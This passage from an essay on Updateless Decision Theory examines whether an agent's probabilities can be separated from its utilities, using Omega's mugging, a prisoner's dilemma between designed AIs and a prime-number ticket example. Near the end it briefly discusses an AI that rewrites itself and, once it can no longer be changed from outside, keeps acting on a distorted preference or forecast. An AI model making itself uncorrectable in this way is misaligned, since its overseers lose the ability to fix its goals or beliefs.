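3. if t, do b; otherwise do a
4. do b

Any probability of t above 1/2 fits this ranking, and so does any utility function that puts a's outcome above b's. A few programs allow too few comparisons to determine exact probabilities and utilities, and a UDT agent that only ever chooses between paying and refusing allows even fewer.

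Blume and colleagues prove the theorem by first constructing a utility function that varies from state to state, then redescribing the outcomes so that it no longer does. In the wife's case, "a dollar while he is well" and "a dollar while he is paralysed" would become different outcomes. Savage's assumption can always be satisfied if outcomes may be redescribed in this way. They conclude that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the list of outcomes.

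This is a problem for UDT, because its outcomes are complete execution histories. A dollar in P1 and a dollar in P2 belong to different histories. Before the designer can say that a dollar is worth the same in both, she has to decide what counts as a dollar in each of two programs that may have nothing else in common. The meaning of the world weights therefore depends on Dai's open problem of translating preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

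### Rescaling a UDT agent

World weights behave like Savage's probabilities without his convention. Only the products matter in the weighted sum w1u1 + w2u2, so doubling w1 and halving u1 leaves the agent's choices unchanged. In the mugging, an agent with a weight of 0.9 on heads chooses exactly like one with equal weights that values a dollar in the heads-world nine times as much as a dollar in the tails-world, so we can't tell the two agents apart by watching what they do in those worlds.

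Logical probabilities are harder to trade away, because P_Y changes with the output. Karni studied a similar case, in which people choose actions, such as a diet, that change the probability of a heart attack. His test carries over to UDT quite easily. Multiply each P_Y(E) by some positive number g(E), and divide U(E) by the same number. Every product stays the same, so every output keeps its score. But the new numbers have to be probabilities, which means that

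Σ P_Y(E) × g(E) = 1 for every output Y

In other words, g must average to one under each of the agent's options. The world weights automatically meet the corresponding condition because they don't depend on the output.

Take the mugging with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, so that Omega is a decent but imperfect predictor. We can leave everything about refusing alone and rescale the histories in which S pays, using g = 0.5 where Omega forecasts payment and g = 5.5 where it doesn't:

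| If S pays | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega forecasts payment | 0.9 | 5,050 | 0.45 | 10,100 |
| Omega forecasts refusal | 0.1 | 50 | 0.55 | 9.09 |
| Expected utility | | 4,550 | | 4,550 |

Refusing still scores 1,100, so the agent pays in either case. We can't tell from its choice whether it trusts Omega's forecast or thinks the forecast is worse than a coin toss but cares a great deal about the prize. The new goal is peculiar, though, because Omega's $10,000 adds about 10,091 points if the agent pays and only 5,000 if it refuses. If we already know that the agent values money dollar for dollar, we can rule this description out, but that knowledge didn't come from its choices.

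Suppose Omega runs a copy of S, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Paying and refusing each lead with certainty to a different history. The average of g under each option is its value on that option's history, so g must equal 1 on both. Zero probabilities stay at zero whatever we multiply them by. The same is true for an agent that can prove what follows from each output, so there is nothing to rescale in either case.

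Between these extremes, the result depends on how much detail U takes into account. If it depends only on whether the agent gets the prize, with chances of 0.9 and 0.2, the conditions are

0.9 × g(prize) + 0.1 × g(no prize) = 1

0.2 × g(prize) + 0.8 × g(no prize) = 1

and the only solution is g = 1 for both. Different actions that lead to the same results with different chances therefore pin the probabilities down, which is how Karni gets a unique prior. But a complete execution history includes what S returned, so no history in which S runs can follow from both paying and refusing. Each condition then stands alone and leaves room to rescale, unless the intuition is certain.

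Even if we find no allowed g, we may not be able to read off the probabilities. An agent with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 pays, but so does one with the same goal and *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3. We could learn more by raising the price. An agent that has enough money and values each dollar equally should pay up to $10,000 × (*a* − *b*), so the price at which it starts refusing gives *a* − *b*, but not *a* or *b* separately.

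A UDT agent can still have definite probabilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that on the standard reading of these theorems, probabilities and utilities are only constructs out of preferences, and nothing guarantees that the constructed probabilities match anyone's degrees of belief. He prefers to start with probabilities and utilities and derive preferences from them, as Dai's algorithm does. An engineer could look inside the program to find *a*, but she wouldn't learn from that whether the number was a good one.

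### What if one distribution supplies every P_Y?

In the evidential approach that Soares attributes to Dai, every P_Y would come from conditioning a single distribution P on the output Y. Expected utility calculated this way is Jeffrey's kind. Joyce (1999) saw Bolker's theorem as an apparent advantage of evidential decision theory, because causal decision theory had always lacked an adequate representation theorem. He set out to supply one for causal decision theory.

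With a single distribution, the condition on g is met automatically. Conditioning on an output Y divides by the total probability of Y, so the probabilities given Y always add up to one. But this also divides Y's score by the average of g under Y, and if these averages differ between outputs, the ranking may change. By Bolker's theorem, the g that preserve every comparison are those of the form cU + d. They give more probability to histories the agent likes, and the matching change in utility keeps the options in the same order.

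Suppose the agent in the mugging starts with even odds on whether it will pay, and we average P and Q as we did for the coast and the hills. If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, averaging raises *a* to about 0.96 and *b* to about 0.40, and paying still ranks first. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, neither changes, because each option still leads to only one history. The probability that the agent will pay does change, from 0.5 to about 0.74, but Dai's sum doesn't use it.

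The same blending works on separate distributions if we rescale each one afterwards so that it adds up to one. But if we are certain of the goal's general form, the intuition's probabilities can still be kept separate from what the agent wants, because cU + d contains U, which makes the blend different for every goal. Dai's intuition takes in programs and outputs, and nothing about what the agent likes. If it had to produce blended probabilities, two agents with opposite goals could ask it about the same run of Omega_Predict and would need different answers.

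## Does the distribution belong to the problem or to the solution?

An intuition that doesn't depend on what the agent wants seems like a tool for solving a decision problem, like a calculator. But a designer still has to choose the intuition, and agents with different intuitions can act differently. In February 2011, two LessWrong members argued about whether the distribution is part of the problem or the solution, in the comments on Armstrong's proposal to replace anticipation with preferences.

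### One object or two?

Call them the objector and the defender. The argument went like this:

1. The objector said that a UDT agent still has a probability distribution over possible worlds, separate from its utility function.
2. The defender denied this. In Dai's formalism it is "all one giant object", which may not come apart into probabilities and utilities. (The defender added that this was probably splitting hairs.)
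3. The objector quoted Dai's definition to show that U is "utility without probability", and that the probabilities come from the mathematical intuition.
4. The defender replied that the intuition's distribution isn't in the problem statement at all. It is "part of the solution". In simple cases we already know how to infer it from the utility function, and it should be possible in principle in the others.
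5. The objector accepted this for agents that can work out nearly everything, since their intuition adds nothing to the axioms of logic. Under logical uncertainty, though, the agent takes an average using the intuition's probabilities, so they do the same job as a prior.

The defender seems to switch from world weights to P_Y between steps 2 and 4. Step 2 is true of world weights, which are inside U and which nobody can separate out if the agent cares about something like the product of the chocolate in two worlds. But step 4 is about P_Y, which is outside U.

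The objector had P_Y in mind from the start. The last comment explains that the everyday idea of a possible world fits an execution history better than a world-program. On that reading, the distribution over possible worlds is P_Y, which is separate from the giant object, as the objector said. The other side was also right if possible worlds are world-programs, because the giant object contains the world weights, which are the distribution over world-programs.

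The same ambiguity had caused confusion in June 2010, when a forum writer described a UDT agent as caring about each possible world according to how probable it had seemed to the agent's builders. Nesov asked what had happened to the probabilities that depend on the agent's decisions. The writer first answered that he meant the function P in Dai's post, then that he meant the list of histories, and finally worked out that his probabilities were weights inside U. Nesov then accepted the description, but said that these weights were unrelated to the intuition's probabilities, which still applied. In his account, the different world-programs represent uncertainty about observations and about where one is, while the different ways one program might run represent logical uncertainty.

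Much of the 2011 quarrel is therefore about a word. It is harder to settle because a number can easily be moved from one distribution to the other. In the 2010 discussion, Nesov and the writer considered an agent with incomplete knowledge of one of its world-programs. Nesov would list every program that the partly known one might be, which turns the agent's ignorance into world weights. The writer had thought of keeping a single entry in the list and having the mathematical intuition handle the ignorance, though he admitted that "mathematical" would then be a less suitable name for it.

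McAllister's version of the formalism allows for this. Suppose Omega_Predict is one of two published versions, and the intuition assigns each a probability of 1/2. The agent can't learn which one Omega uses by studying both versions, however long it studies them. That 1/2 is part of P_Y, but the agent couldn't have inferred it from the problem.

### What counts as the problem?

The defender's vocabulary had already appeared in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. One participant there divided an artificial intelligence into preference and the power to reason about consequences, and compared it to engineering software. An engineer enters a plan for a building and what it has to achieve. The software applies the laws of mechanics to predict what will happen to the building, or to find dimensions that will work. Preference is the problem statement, and inference is what solves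 it. (The participant's worry was that people can act on their preferences but can't write them all down, so nobody can type in the problem.)

On this division, U belongs to the problem and P_Y to the solution. If two engineering programs disagree about whether a beam will hold, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the client wants the building for. Similarly, Omega_Predict's code determines how it runs. An agent that reasoned better would correct its forecast of that run without changing what it wants.

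The opposing argument is that U and the world-programs don't determine what the agent does. In an example from Dai's own thread, Omega asks two people to design an AI each. The AIs will face some puzzles alone and then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with their source code hidden. Each designer gets whatever her AI scores.

Dai expected the designers to want their AIs to defect, because nothing connects one designer's decision to the other's. A critic answered that both designers are trying to work out the smart thing to do, which is already a logical connection. Take the usual payoffs, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. Let *c* be the chance that the other side cooperates if you do, and *d* the chance that it cooperates if you defect. Then

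expected payoff from cooperating = 3c

expected payoff from defecting = 5d + (1 − d) = 1 + 4d

If the decisions are unrelated, *c* equals *d* and defecting is always better. If *c* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Two agents could agree about every payoff and still play differently because they disagree about how one mind's reasoning bears on another's. Predicting what a UDT agent will do therefore requires knowing its mathematical intuition as well as its goal, and McAllister lists that intuition right after the utility function among the things to specify.

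I don't think the list proves much, however, since it describes a complete algorithm.

A chess program needs a rule for scoring unfinished positions, and programs with different rules will make different moves, but they are all playing chess. The list even includes the histories that each program might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know", which is a matter of knowledge and not of goals, so a designer may have to supply a number without being free to choose its value.

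### When the agent can work everything out

If the agent can prove what follows from each of its outputs, then each P_Y gives probability one to a single history, and the defender is right that nobody has to specify the distribution by hand.

The defender's phrase "from the utility function" is slightly inaccurate. The distribution comes from the programs, and U matters only because it scores the histories of those particular programs. An agent that wanted to lose as much money as possible would face the same Omega_Predict and should arrive at the same P_Y.

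The axioms the objector mentions matter less than they might seem to, because any system with enough arithmetic to represent a calculation step by step can prove what a program returns if the program eventually stops. The choice of axioms makes a difference for programs that may run forever. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, a program that searches it for a contradiction will never stop. Peano arithmetic can't prove that the search will never stop, but stronger systems can. Agents with different axioms might therefore disagree about how likely the search is to stop, even though the program can run in only one way.

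### When it runs out of time

A 300-digit number is either prime or it isn't. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $200 if a certain 300-digit number is prime, and has to decide before it can run a full test. About one in 690 numbers of that length is prime, and a few quick checks improve on that figure:

| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Average payout | Choice |
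|---|---|---|---|
| Only its length | 1 in 690 | $0.29 | Don't buy |
| It is odd | 1 in 345 | $0.58 | Don't buy |
| It isn't divisible by 3 either | 1 in 230 | $0.87 | Don't buy |
| It isn't divisible by 5 either | 1 in 184 | $1.09 | Buy |
| It passes a full test | 1 | $200 | Buy |

The agent values money the same way in every row. Two agents that stop at different rows will choose differently, which is the objector's point, but they will end up agreeing if both keep calculating. However, if one designer puts a world weight of 0.9 on P1 and another puts 0.1 on it, no amount of calculation will bring their agents closer to agreement.

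It is less clear why 1 in 230 is the right answer for an agent that has got as far as the third row. The critic who called it cheating to tailor an intuition to a single game thought that a general algorithm should supply such answers, and that the answers would change as the algorithm got more resources. The other participant asked whether this meant that one ideal intuition fixes the probabilities for every game and every amount of computing. The critic replied "More or less", but saw no point in insisting on a single intuition as long as the criteria for choosing it weren't specific to a particular game. The critic called UDT a "science problem", in which people still had to find out what a mathematical intuition is supposed to be.

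This may be too hopeful. The table looks tidy because number theory supplies the rates, but there is no such theory for most programs. The distribution the agent infers from the problem also depends partly on how the program is written. As a commenter pointed out in another thread, a reasoner with limited resources may be able to prove different things about two programs that compute the same result. For example, the agent may well buy the ticket if the world-program gives the number in digits, but if the program gives the same number as a product of two smaller numbers, the agent sees at once that it isn't prime.

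One participant in the 2011 thread asked whether the prior was part of the software in one's head, in which case "where should I tweak my mind if I want to win the lottery?" Another, who wanted to treat the prior as something with a right answer, replied that it describes what we *ought* to expect, so tweaking your mind doesn't change it. If this view could be made to work, world weights would have a right answer too, and the caring view would be wrong. But the second participant admitted that, as with morality, we have no explicit definition of what we ought to expect.

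### When the agent has to ignore what it knows

The writer from the 2010 discussion suggested picturing a UDT agent as caring only about whether its act maximises a fixed function that its builder put into it. This agent doesn't mind giving Omega $100, because it considers that the right act. World weights fit into such a function reasonably well, but logical probabilities don't seem to. An agent with the third row of the table built into its idea of rightness would refuse the ticket even after proving that the number was prime, and would still think it had acted rightly.

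Yet the logically updateless agent does something very similar when it pays Omega over a digit of pi that it knows is odd.

Suppose Ann writes an AI before anyone has calculated the digit, and Ben writes one the day after a laboratory publishes it. Both AIs have the same world-program, value every dollar equally, and are certain that Omega predicts correctly. Each keeps the logical probabilities its designer had while writing it. When Omega appears, both AIs can verify that the digit is odd, but only Ann's pays.

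Neither AI is wrong about pi, so there is no error for better reasoning to correct. The defender could say that either Ann or Ben picked the wrong stage of reasoning, and that a complete theory would show which. Perhaps it would, but we can't determine this from the programs, U, or any theorem about digits. Until there is such a theory, the designer has to supply the stage much as she supplies the world weights, and the objector is right to compare these probabilities to a prior.

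In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai had proposed a different line between the problem and the solution. In what he called exceptionless decision theory, the AI works out what its creator would have written in a table listing the best output for every possible input. The creator's prior, utility function, decision theory and memories from the time of coding are all given. But Dai imagined her filling in the table with unlimited time and computing power, which would remove her uncertainty about any digit of pi. Such an AI could pay when Omega tosses a coin that its creator hadn't seen, and refuse when Omega uses an odd digit of pi. Ann's AI would then agree with Ben's.

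This treats ordinary probabilities as part of the problem and logical ones as part of the solution, which is roughly what the defender wanted. It also makes the AI's behavior depend on more facts about its creator than one might like. A reader asked about a creator who follows causal decision theory and starts coding after Omega has made its prediction, and Dai agreed that her AI wouldn't pay. Another critic objected that a human creator runs on "BRAINS, not a decision theory", and that we can learn nothing about good design from what she happens to run on. Dai replied that he was only exploring the implications, not claiming that this was a good way to build an AI.

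### When the agent provably won't do it

In the mugging with a coin, an agent that refuses to pay still needs *a*, the chance of a favourable forecast if it pays. More calculation brought the agent closer to the truth in the prime number case, but here it may only bring the agent closer to a proof that it won't pay. Once the agent has that proof, any conclusion follows from supposing that it does pay.

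So the defender can't say that a better reasoner would correct *a*, unless "better" means more than knowing more theorems. But *a* isn't a preference either, because a designer who sets it at 0.99 is making a claim about Omega_Predict. In the hard cases, nobody knows how to check that claim.

The existence of easy cases is some reason to think that the claim can be right or wrong. For example, people who accept UDT agree that *a* should be 1 if Omega_Predict runs a copy of S. In the two-copy game, however, the two intuitions that passed every test conflict about what copy 2 would do if copy 1 returned B, and we can't choose between them by asking which one wins. A theory of logical counterfactuals might settle the question, and then the defender would have the stronger position in this case too.

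Without one, we could treat whatever the agent believes about the options it rejects as one more preference. In the 2009 thread, one participant said this works for mistakes in general, since you can describe any agent that makes a mistake as simply preferring things that way. Suppose an AI starts out with causal decision theory and rewrites itself to do better on Newcomb's problem. The new AI might still take both boxes in some cases, such as when the predictor examined it before the rewrite. You could call it a perfect reasoner that happens to prefer $1,000 in any Newcomb's problem set before a certain midnight. Another participant replied that this AI is just losing, and that if we call its behaviour a preference, we might as well use the word for "the ripples in a water pond".

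The reply is right about how to describe the AI, because a goal that mentions only money is much simpler than one with a list of dates. But the first participant was also worried that once an AI has settled into a consistent design and can no longer be changed from outside, it will keep acting on the distorted preference, wherever the distortion came from.

The same thing can happen to a bad forecast. Suppose an agent refuses to pay because it wrongly thinks that Omega_Predict ignores S, and it then replaces itself with a faster program that contains only the policy "refuse". An agent that didn't care about the world with the prize would have left the same program. Correcting the forecast later requires the intuition and the utility function to be stored separately, and the new program contains neither.
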